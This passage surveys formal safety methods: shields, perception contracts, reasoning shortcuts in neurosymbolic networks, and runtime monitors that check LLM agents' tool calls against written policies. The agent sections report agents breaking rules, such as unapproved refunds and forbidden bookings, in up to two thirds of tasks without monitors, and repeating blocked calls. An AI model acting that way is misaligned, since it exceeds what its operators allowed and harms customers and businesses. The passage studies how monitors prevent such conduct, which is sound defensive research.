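Phasing the shield out works better than switching it off suddenly because the agent still has some protection when it first experiences the penalties for unsafe actions. Even after a sudden switch-off, the agents had half as many violations as those that never had a shield. Könighofer and colleagues found the opposite in most of their experiments, where agents trained with a shield were less safe without it. The results may differ because Carr's agents kept learning for thousands of episodes after the switch-off and had time to correct habits formed under the shield.

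Five violations in 5,000 episodes is an average rate of 0.1% across the six tasks tested. Even if there had been no violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence, and it could be much higher in a maze with a different layout. While the shield is on, no violations occur in any sequence of events that the model allows, including sequences that did not come up in the tests.

Carr and colleagues nevertheless mention a reason for removing the shield. A network that acts alone may be easier to analyse with a verifier, which then doesn't have to take the shield into account. Training that phases out the shield would produce a network that is likely to pass verification, though the guarantee would have to come from the verifier.

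## Whether a perception network's symbols mean what the rules assume

"Stop for pedestrians" is easy to write as a rule about symbols, but a camera produces pixels, and nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs, and adds that anyone who could write such a formula could detect the signs with an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Instead, a perception network turns the image into symbols such as "pedestrian", and the rules apply to those. Shields assume that the symbols are accurate, and the semantic loss only trains a network to make them consistent with the rules.

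### Defining a term with a second network

Xie and colleagues use another network, which they call a specification network, to supply the missing definition. Suppose *f* is the network that drives the car, and engineers train *g* only to recognise stop signs. For an image *x*, the property is

if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

A verifier can put both networks into one query and search for an image in which *g* detects a sign but *f* does not slow down. Xie and colleagues built such a verifier by modifying an existing one, Marabou. They tested it on small networks that recognize handwritten digits or German traffic signs, with at most three hidden layers of 35 units.

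| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If *g* recognises a class, *f* outputs that class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved |
| If the image resembles the training data, *f* classifies it correctly and confidently | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| *f* and *g* give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 verification tasks ended in a proof, and those proofs probably mean little. The researchers had shrunk the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and suspect that *g* then failed to recognise the signs at all. In that case, the "if" part of the property would never be true, so any network would satisfy it. The many counterexamples are less surprising, because nobody had trained the networks to have these properties.

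The tests do show that specification networks can make counterexamples more useful. For the property about resembling the training data, *g* is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input but does so poorly for unfamiliar images. Without this condition, the verifier's counterexamples looked like random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that resembled a digit. With it, the examples they show resemble digits.

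A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of *g*. If both networks miss a stop sign covered in snow, the property holds even though the car doesn't stop. If *g* mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the verifier may report a counterexample even though *f*'s output to keep driving was correct. Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks. An official network would still make mistakes, and someone would have to measure them on labelled images.

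### How wrong perception may be

Engineers can work out which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate, instead of defining a pedestrian or a lane. Nautilus, a science magazine, compares this to driving with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows it is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turn this idea into a formal condition. They start with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect, and with the invariant from that proof. A perception contract is a formula *C*(*p*, *e*) about the true value *p* and the network's estimate *e*. It must guarantee that

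if the state satisfies the invariant and *C*(*p*, *e*) is true, the controller's response to *e* preserves the invariant.

If the network's estimates always satisfy the contract, the system stays safe by induction, provided the model covers everything the real environment can do.

The cruise controller shows why the contract need not be a fixed limit on the error. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, full acceleration is safe only if the gap exceeds 17.35 m, while full braking is always safe inside the invariant. Suppose a simple controller accelerates fully if the estimated gap is more than 20 m and otherwise brakes fully. At this speed, the contract is

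true gap > 17.35 m, or estimated gap ≤ 20 m.

The network may overestimate a true gap of 12 m by 8 m, but one of 17 m by only 3 m. Any estimate is safe when the true gap is above 17.35 m, and any underestimate is safe at smaller gaps.

Real contracts are more complicated, so Astorga and colleagues generate them automatically. A learning program proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless estimates from a set of recorded images. A solver then looks for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program learns a new tree that excludes it. In one region of states, the resulting contract for a lane-keeping car was

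if *y* + θ + *d* + ψ ≥ 0.163, then *y* + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and *y* + θ + *d* + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132,

where *y* and θ are the true distance from the centre line and the true heading, and *d* and ψ are the estimates. A person can read this formula but would hardly have thought of it.

The researchers used 24,144 simulated camera images for the car and divided its states into 40 regions by distance and heading. Their original invariant required the car to get closer to the centre line, or better aligned with it, at every step. This was too strict, because near the line even a tiny error can make the car steer slightly the wrong way. With the speed fixed at 2.8 metres per second and contracts based only on the size of the errors, the program succeeded in 31 regions, and in 38 after the researchers relaxed the invariant near the line. Contracts that use the true and estimated values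 separately covered only 33 regions at this speed. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, they covered all 40, compared with 36 for contracts based on the size of the errors. For a robot that drives between rows of maize, contracts that use the two values separately covered all 25 regions.

The car was not safe, because its perception network often failed when the car was at the edge of the road and pointing outwards, and the controller then drove it off the road. The network violates the contracts for such regions, which accept only the harmless estimates. On new simulated drives with the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates more than 99.8% of the time in regions where all the training estimates had been harmless, and 80% to 89% of the time in the other regions. Some of the contracts lack a complete proof, because the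 researchers accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples.

Checking the contract while the car drives can reveal dangers that have not yet caused harm. In one case, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road and estimated the car's position incorrectly. At low speed the car stayed within its invariant, but the same estimate would have broken the invariant at a higher speed. The estimate violates the contract in both cases. But the check requires the car's true position, so engineers can use it only where extra sensors measure that position, such as on a test track.

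Later work extends the idea. *Refining Perception Contracts* applies it to automated landing. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) looks for the range of lighting and weather in which a vision-based system stays stable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse to infer which true states are possible given an estimate, then applies a risk heuristic.

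### An assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can also compute the permitted errors without any images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

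The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, and first confirmed that this model is safe with perfect perception. They then let the network output anything at any time. An algorithm worked backwards from the unsafe states, as in shield synthesis, and removed every output that would lead to one. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of outputs that keep the aircraft safe. It applies to any network, camera or weather, because the calculation doesn't use images.

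Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points 12 to 35 degrees to the right. It must turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the heading limit. The coarsest model has three positions and three headings, so three of the network's nine possible outputs make the controller turn left. The controller therefore still turns left if the network wrongly reports the position as central or the heading as straight, but not if it makes both errors.

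TaxiNet would often fail this requirement. The researchers ran it on 11,108 images and built a model of its errors. In that model, TaxiNet classifies an aircraft this far to the right as central 40% of the time. It classifies an aircraft pointing right as pointing straight 38% of the time and as pointing left 11% of the time. If the position and heading errors are independent, as the model assumes, TaxiNet gives an unsafe output about 26% of the time when the aircraft is both this far right and pointing right.

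The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor. For the coarsest model, the monitor has seven states and took 0.08 seconds to generate. With 303 possible outputs, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks the two safety rules. It also showed that the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitor therefore guarantees safety, but with a poor network it would stop the aircraft too soon for the aircraft to be useful.

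This monitor can work without the true position only because each command in the model has exactly one result, so the starting point and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. A real aircraft also drifts in the wind. If the model included this drift, the monitor would have to permit fewer sequences of outputs, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems it would permit none. A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), replaces the camera and network with a model of their measured error rates. It yields probabilities instead of guarantees, and the probabilities hold only if the test images are representative of real operation.

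### Temporal rules about what a camera sees

Rules about events over time can help to train a perception network. *LASER* (Huang, Li and Naik, 2023) trains networks to describe videos as scene graphs, which list the objects at each moment and the relations between them. Labelling every frame by hand would be expensive, so LASER starts from ordinary captions. Given the caption "a hand picks up a cup and puts it on the table", a language model could write a specification that requires the hand to hold the cup first and the cup to be on the table later. A reasoning program then measures how well the network's scene graph matches the specification, and training improves the match. Huang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three video datasets. But the caption does not indicate which pixels show the cup, so a good match does not prove that the network has identified it.

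The same kind of rule can monitor a finished network. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks temporal rules about detected objects and their positions, and is connected to the driving simulator CARLA. A user might require, for example, that a pedestrian detected in the middle of one frame is still detected in the next. Such a rule exposes inconsistent perception without ground-truth labels. But it does not help if the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, because the rule applies only to pedestrians that have already been detected.

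*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. Its network looks at images and predicts by what margin the scene satisfies each of several basic rules. The researchers compare these predictions with known values on a separate set of examples to get an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Users can then combine the basic rules into new specifications without retraining the network. On a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads, the bounds over long periods were up to four times tighter than those from a simpler method, which predicts only the current situation and reconstructs the history. The simpler method was better over short periods.

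*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines the basic terms of a rule, such as "the gripper is holding an object", directly on a network's internal representations. This avoids translating images into a few measured quantities, but users have to trust that the representations capture the intended meaning of "holding".

### When the right decision comes from the wrong symbols

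A network can satisfy every rule even when its symbols have the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In their main example, a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. Its network learns only from the correct decisions, "stop" or "go", without labels for what each image shows. If the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should, so no test of its decisions can reveal the error. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

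| Scene | Network's report | Car | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Green light, empty road | Green light | Goes | Goes |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes, and hits the pedestrian |

Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a way of assigning symbols that fits the training data as well as any other but differs from the true assignment. Training for longer does not remove a shortcut, because the fit to the training data cannot improve any further.

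### Counting the shortcuts

Let *g* stand for what is really in the scene, α(*g*) for the symbols the network reports, and β for the rule that turns symbols into a decision. If the network always reports the same symbols for the same kind of scene, α fits the training data exactly when

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

Marconato and colleagues count the functions α that meet this condition. One of them is correct, and all the others are shortcuts.

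The car's rule is simple enough that its shortcuts can be counted by hand. If we ignore the green light, there are four kinds of scene, depending on whether the light is red and whether a pedestrian is present. For the scene with neither, the network must report neither. Each of the other three requires a stop, and the network can report any of the three combinations that lead to one. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions, 26 of which are shortcuts, though extra information reduces the number.

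| Information available in training | Functions that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The car's decisions | 27 | 26 |
| The car's and the ambulance's decisions | 4 | 3 |
| The car's decisions, and whether each image shows a pedestrian | 4 | 3 |
| The car's decisions, and labels for both symbols | 1 | 0 |

The three shortcuts in the middle rows are harmless for these two vehicles because they misreport the light only when a pedestrian is present, and both vehicles then stop whatever the light.

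The network's design can also prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use the term disentanglement for a design in which each symbol can depend only on its own part of the scene, so that a pedestrian cannot affect the report about the light. With such a design, training on the car's decisions alone leaves no shortcuts here, but only because the training data contain all four kinds of scene. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, a network that never reports pedestrians also fits the data, since the red light is enough to make the car stop. A car using that network would drive into a pedestrian at a green light.

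*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same with the two terms swapped, so we cannot tell from decisions based on it whether a network has swapped the two symbols. The ambulance's rule breaks this symmetry.

### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining networks with rules: the semantic loss; DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic to compute decisions from the symbols; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use a fuzzy-logic penalty. In one task, the networks saw pairs of handwritten digits and learned only from their sums. The training data included every pair of digits, and the researchers kept only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these networks had still learned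 a shortcut. None learned a shortcut when the researchers made the networks process each digit separately.

Separate processing was not enough for the networks to identify the digits correctly when the data were incomplete. In a harder version of the task, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd ones. The networks still scored 85 to 99 out of 100 for the sums but below 1 for the digits. The table gives the digit scores after various remedies.

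| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for using some digits more than others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, and reconstructing the image from the symbols | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Labels for digits and reconstruction, without the penalty | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |

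Reconstruction alone did not improve the digit scores, although it should help because a network that classifies two different digits as the same one can't redraw both images correctly. No single remedy worked for all three methods. The best combination for the semantic loss, labels with reconstruction, raised its score only to 61.5 and barely improved the scores of the other two methods.

Giving the networks two tasks was more reliable. In another test with few examples, networks that learned only sums scored 0 on the digits, and those that learned only products scored 38 to 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98. This approach requires finding another task that depends on the same symbols and collecting the correct answers for it.

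The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes. The network outputs 21 symbols, such as "road clear", and the rules map these to four possible actions.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty for uneven use of symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

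The labels improved the symbols by 21 points but made the actions three points worse. An engineer who looked only at the actions would have chosen the network with worse symbols. Labeling also takes a lot of work, since people have to mark 21 symbols in every image, and their mistakes can teach the network the wrong meaning. For left turns, many labels were wrong, and the network's symbols remained poor.

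Three other projects try to detect or reduce shortcuts:

- Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a set of adjustable tasks with measures of symbol quality. It includes formal procedures that check whether a task allows shortcuts. From their experiments they conclude that getting good symbols is "a far-from-solved problem", both for networks that use rules and for those that don't.
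- *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks and compares their symbols. If one reports a pedestrian and another a red light in the same image, users know not to trust either symbol and can collect labels for such images first. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. The method exposes shortcuts only if the networks have learned different ones.
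- Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each network output to exactly one symbol. On variants of the digit tasks, this led to significantly fewer shortcuts than methods that use soft probabilities.

### What a proof about symbols covers

A proof about a network's symbols applies to the real world only to the extent that the symbols are correct, and shortcuts can make them wrong. In the ambulance example, a verifier could prove that the vehicle brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the proof is still valid but never applies to a real pedestrian. A shield that checks the reported symbols, or an output layer that makes them consistent, also depends on the symbols being correct.

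Perception contracts make this gap explicit. A solver can prove that the system is safe if perception satisfies the contract, but engineers have to measure whether it does, because nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which situation. The required accuracy can be very high. A network that processes 20 images per second and violates its contract on one image in 10,000 does so about every eight minutes. A violation may not cause a crash, but the safety proof no longer applies from that moment. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent test images without a violation, and successive video frames are not independent.

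Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper that came out of an October 2026 workshop held by CNRS, the French national research organisation. They name shared meaning between the network and the rules as one of the field's two main challenges, along with the amount of computation required. They argue that a guarantee covers what the user wants only if the specification expresses it and the system uses the symbols with their intended meanings. In their example, a network sees three digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule for every image by reading every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

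They expect each available remedy to solve only part of the problem. People can label the symbols directly, but this gives up an advertised benefit of combining networks with rules, that training needs few labels. Pretrained vision-language models can supply the labels instead, but their mistakes may carry over. Feedback from users about a system's behaviour doesn't ensure that its internal symbols are right. Adding rules narrows down the possible meanings but may still leave more than one.

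Marra and colleagues still favour keeping the symbols explicit, because users can then see which symbols led to a decision and correct the wrong ones. In the ambulance example, an engineer checking the symbols would see "red light" next to a picture of a pedestrian at a green light. Where full certification is not feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest probability bounds, certifying individual components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that the perception network should output, along with a label such as "pedestrian", the evidence, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the label is reliable. It should also be able to output "unknown". A fallback controller could then take over when the network cannot identify what is on the road, though a network that has learned a shortcut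 may output the wrong symbol with full confidence.

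## Tests of explicit rules around language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, and it acts by issuing tool calls. A call such as "refund customer 7, 150 dollars" consists of a name and some arguments, so a program can compare it with a rule before running it. In this respect, agents are easier to check than systems that rely on camera images, because a perception network has to process an image before any rule can apply to it.

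Engineers check an agent's tool calls because they can't prove the same rules about the model. Even alpha-beta-CROWN often fails on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The smallest agent in the studies below has 800 million parameters, and a useful proof would have to cover every conversation a customer might have with it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that many organisations buy their models from vendors who keep updating them, so they can't rely on retraining to control the agent's behaviour. They do control the interface between the agent and its tools.

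### From a written policy to a check

Most of the systems in these studies follow the same steps:

1. People or a language model split the written policy into single requirements and pick out those that concern tool calls.
2. They turn each requirement into predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false, and a rule that connects them, often over time.
3. They choose how to decide each predicate. Code can read an amount from the call or look up an earlier event in the log. If the predicate depends on free text, a small language model may have to classify it.
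4. While the agent works, a runtime monitor evaluates the rules on every proposed call. It runs the call, blocks it, or sends it back with an explanation so that the agent can correct it.

The monitor is a kind of post-shield, but it usually leaves the agent to replace a blocked call. Some monitors can also refer a doubtful call to a person. In the system of Kekatos and colleagues, a keyword check can only report that a rule is "presumably violated", and the operator decides in advance whether to block such calls or pass them on for review.

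### A refund rule on three tool calls

Suppose a shop's policy is that the agent may pay a refund only after checking the customer's identity, and may refund more than 100 dollars only with a manager's approval. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use a form of temporal logic that suits such rules. Besides G ("at every step"), it has the operator O, which means "now or at some earlier step". The policy becomes

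G(refund(*c*, *x*) → O verified(*c*)) ∧ G((refund(*c*, *x*) ∧ *x* > 100) → O approved(*c*, *x*)).

Here refund(*c*, *x*) is true when the agent proposes to pay *x* dollars to customer *c*, verified(*c*) is true when the customer passes an identity check, and approved(*c*, *x*) is true when a manager approves that amount.

| Proposed call | Identity rule | Approval rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
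| 1. Check the identity of customer 7 (succeeds) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Run |
| 2. Refund customer 7, 80 dollars | Satisfied by call 1 | Does not apply, since 80 ≤ 100 | Run |
| 3. Refund customer 7, 150 dollars | Satisfied by call 1 | Violated, since the log has no approval | Block |

The monitor returns a message to the agent that the 150-dollar refund needs approval. If the agent gets approval and repeats the call, the monitor allows it. If the agent had tried to pay the 80 dollars before the identity check, the monitor would have blocked that call too.

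Both rules concern only what happened before a refund, so the monitor can always satisfy them by blocking the refund. It therefore doesn't need a winning region. The shield for the vehicle approaching a wall did need one, because some states left the vehicle no safe action.

Even this short formula involves decisions that the policy leaves open. If a customer returns two items at 80 dollars each, the formula allows both refunds, although the shop may have meant the limit to apply to the whole order. Under O, an approval also never expires, so the agent could pay the same 150 dollars twice. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying each confirmation to one exact action and letting the agent use it only once. Kekatos and colleagues also record who issued each approval and ignore any from the agent itself.

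### How much of a policy can become a check

A monitor can enforce only rules that someone has stated, which limits how far this approach extends. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety or security requirements. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term.

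They then analysed three policies requirement by requirement. Two came from benchmarks with usable rules: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. For MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, language models generated the policy, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

Explicit checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, or 74% overall. Nearly all of these 93 requirements needed only simple measures, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, while five needed temporal logic or a way to track where information flows.

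The remaining requirements fell into four groups: tone and manner, not inventing information, following a prescribed procedure, and rules that depend on common sense. One common-sense rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Engineers could instead check for the exact word "compensation", but that would be a cruder rule. A monitor of tool calls also can't stop an agent from telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the agent hasn't issued one.

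The 74% figure comes from three policies, one of them artificial, and the researchers classified the requirements themselves. The figure applies to agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues put the full policy in the agents' instructions and ran them on all three benchmarks, with and without the checks. The table gives the share of tasks in which an unchecked agent broke an enforceable requirement, and the share of tasks completed at the first attempt.

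| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, airline (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench (300 tasks) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero, which was certain in advance because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. Task success is more informative, since the checks could have prevented agents from finishing their work. Success rose in every row, but the increases on the airline tasks were not statistically significant. On MedAgentBench, an agent that wrote its own web requests instead of using the eight prepared tools succeeded in 64% of tasks without checks, and 67% is not significantly better.

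Hong and colleagues suggest that agents succeed more often because an error message prompts them to try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result. GPT-5 broke rules less than half as often as GPT-4o, so the strongest models of late 2026 may break even fewer.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate the policies of τ²-bench into rules. Their measurement is more independent because they counted violations with a separate set of rules written by hand. Their agent used an open model with 26 billion parameters.

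| Domain | Changes to the database that broke a rule, without and with checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks, five runs each) | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail (114 tasks, four runs each) | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in average success was statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed in two, three or four runs of the same task. Yu and colleagues point out that a forbidden cancellation or booking change leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, so the benchmark already counts it as a failure. Blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover. With the checks, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353.

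What the monitor tells an agent when it refuses a call also matters. Sankar and colleagues tested five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Without checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When the monitor reported only that it had not executed the call, success dropped significantly, to 68.9%. When it also named the violated rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly below the unchecked rate. The hints reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same forbidden call less often. With hints, agents eventually completed only 9.1% of the actions that the monitor had refused, compared with 5.5% without hints. Many of the refused actions that they never completed were ones that the policy prohibited altogether.

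### A planner that does not know the rules

The agents in these experiments had the policy in their instructions, so their knowledge of the rules also influenced the results. Kekatos and colleagues removed this influence by using a simple scripted planner that had no access to the rules. In their simulation, the planner organises a medical evacuation and sends the patient's record to a facility, choosing the fastest option. The rules restrict which facilities may receive a record containing personal health information, and require prior authority to release it.

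The experiment covered 400 episodes with varying conditions, such as whether the fastest facility was a permitted one. Without the monitor, the planner delivered the record in every episode but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the monitor, there were no violations, and the planner delivered the record in 85.0% of episodes. The monitor intervened in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record. In the other 60, it gave up because no permitted facility was reachable, which accounts for the entire drop in deliveries. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

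This design isolates the effect of enforcement well, but it probably overstates how easily a real agent would recover. The scripted planner interprets every refusal correctly, trying the next facility if the destination is wrong and requesting authority if it is missing, whereas a language model may misread the refusal or repeat the call. The researchers also ran a small language model under ordinary instructions, for 12 episodes with the monitor and 12 without. It reached a forbidden state once without the monitor and never with it, but one case is too few to show a difference. The monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode, so enforcement can be a burden even when the agent would seldom have broken a rule.

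### Guiding an agent through a procedure

Some policies require certain actions as well as forbidding others. In Anand and colleagues' main example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking and forbids flights for trips under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops has broken neither rule, but it has not booked the trip. MENTOR therefore adds the requirement F booked, where F means "eventually", and treats the booking as an outstanding obligation until the booking tool confirms it.

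As in shield synthesis, a program converts the rules into a game between the agent and its environment. It then marks the calls that would make compliance impossible and those that would bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. A separate solver checks the arguments of each call. If an agent requests a business-class ticket without the urgent reason that the manual requires, MENTOR blocks the request and suggests the same booking in economy class. On a similar task, AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative. In five runs, the agent never booked a flight.

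Anand and colleagues count a task as reliable only if the agent completes it correctly in all five runs. On four task sets of 43 to 57 cases each, MENTOR raised the share of reliable tasks by 3 to 27 percentage points for both commercial models they tested, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest gains are within statistical error, and the same research group built the benchmark. On banking tasks from another group's benchmark, MENTOR raised the share for the small open model Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%.

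The guarantee for duties is weaker than the one for forbidden calls. The monitor blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, but in the first of these benchmarks it stopped doing so after 25 tool calls. MENTOR is also not designed for tasks that require the agent to talk to people, so it could not yet run the refund desk.

### When a model decides the predicates

Code can decide exactly whether 150 is greater than 100 or whether the log contains an identity check, but a language model may have to judge whether a manager's message amounts to approval. If the model mistakes 2% of non-approvals for approvals, the monitor will allow 2 of every 100 large refunds that lacked approval, even though it evaluates the formula without error. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for sequences of tool calls, marks the conditions that it leaves to a language-model classifier.

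An earlier system relied on models much more heavily. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, had GPT-4o extract temporal rules from policy documents, and used a language-model agent to plan how to check each predicate. ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight and compares two situations, one with the proposed action and one without it. The probability of a situation is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies),

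and the system allows the action if it makes the situation more probable, or at least not much less so. A strong rule can therefore outweigh a weaker one. Suppose that an unapproved refund breaks the approval rule, with weight 2, but satisfies a rule that the shop must honour valid returns, with weight 3. The score is e³ (about 20) with the refund and e² (about 7) without it, so the refund goes through.

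Chen and colleagues weighted the rules because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly would cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of rule violations with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, better than earlier guards. It still missed about one violation in ten, whereas a check written in code catches every violation its rule covers, provided its data are correct.

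*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) limits the model's role by compiling a policy into a Python program. The program asks a small model narrow questions, uses ordinary code for exact matters such as counting words, and combines the answers. During compilation, a strong model invents cases in which the program might deviate from the policy, another reading of the full policy supplies the correct answers, and SCOPE revises the program to match them. Mazza and Levi tested the programs on four tasks with 71 to 286 test cases.

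| Task | Small model given the whole policy | SCOPE with the same small model | GPT-5.5 given the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Judge whether a support agent escalated a complaint correctly | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Check a plan in a long record of an agent's work | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Identify the dashboard tiles a user means (overlap score) | 38% | 78% | 82% |

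Splitting the policy into simple questions made the small model far more accurate, though a competing method that searches for whole workflows did better on the escalation task, scoring 86%. The programs also gave more consistent answers. Over five runs of the tile task, two open models running SCOPE changed their answer at least once in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consistency is useful for auditing, but a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that their programs are only as correct as the strong model's reading of the policy, and that verifying them remains an open problem.

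Strong models make mistakes on exact questions too. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 of the database changes that their hand-written rules had checked. The model and the rules disagreed on 77 of them, and the record showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases. For example, it said that four bookings made 23 hours earlier were outside a 24-hour cancellation period. The rules were wrong in three cases. Another 43 disagreements came from different readings of the policy, most often on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several announced changes or only one. If it covers several, the unchecked airline agent's violation rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The airline has to decide which reading it meant, because no method of checking can settle that.

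### When the translation is wrong

A monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate τ²-bench's policies into rules, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not have worked as written. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. A larger model made the same kinds of errors. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, although the airline system had no login tool.

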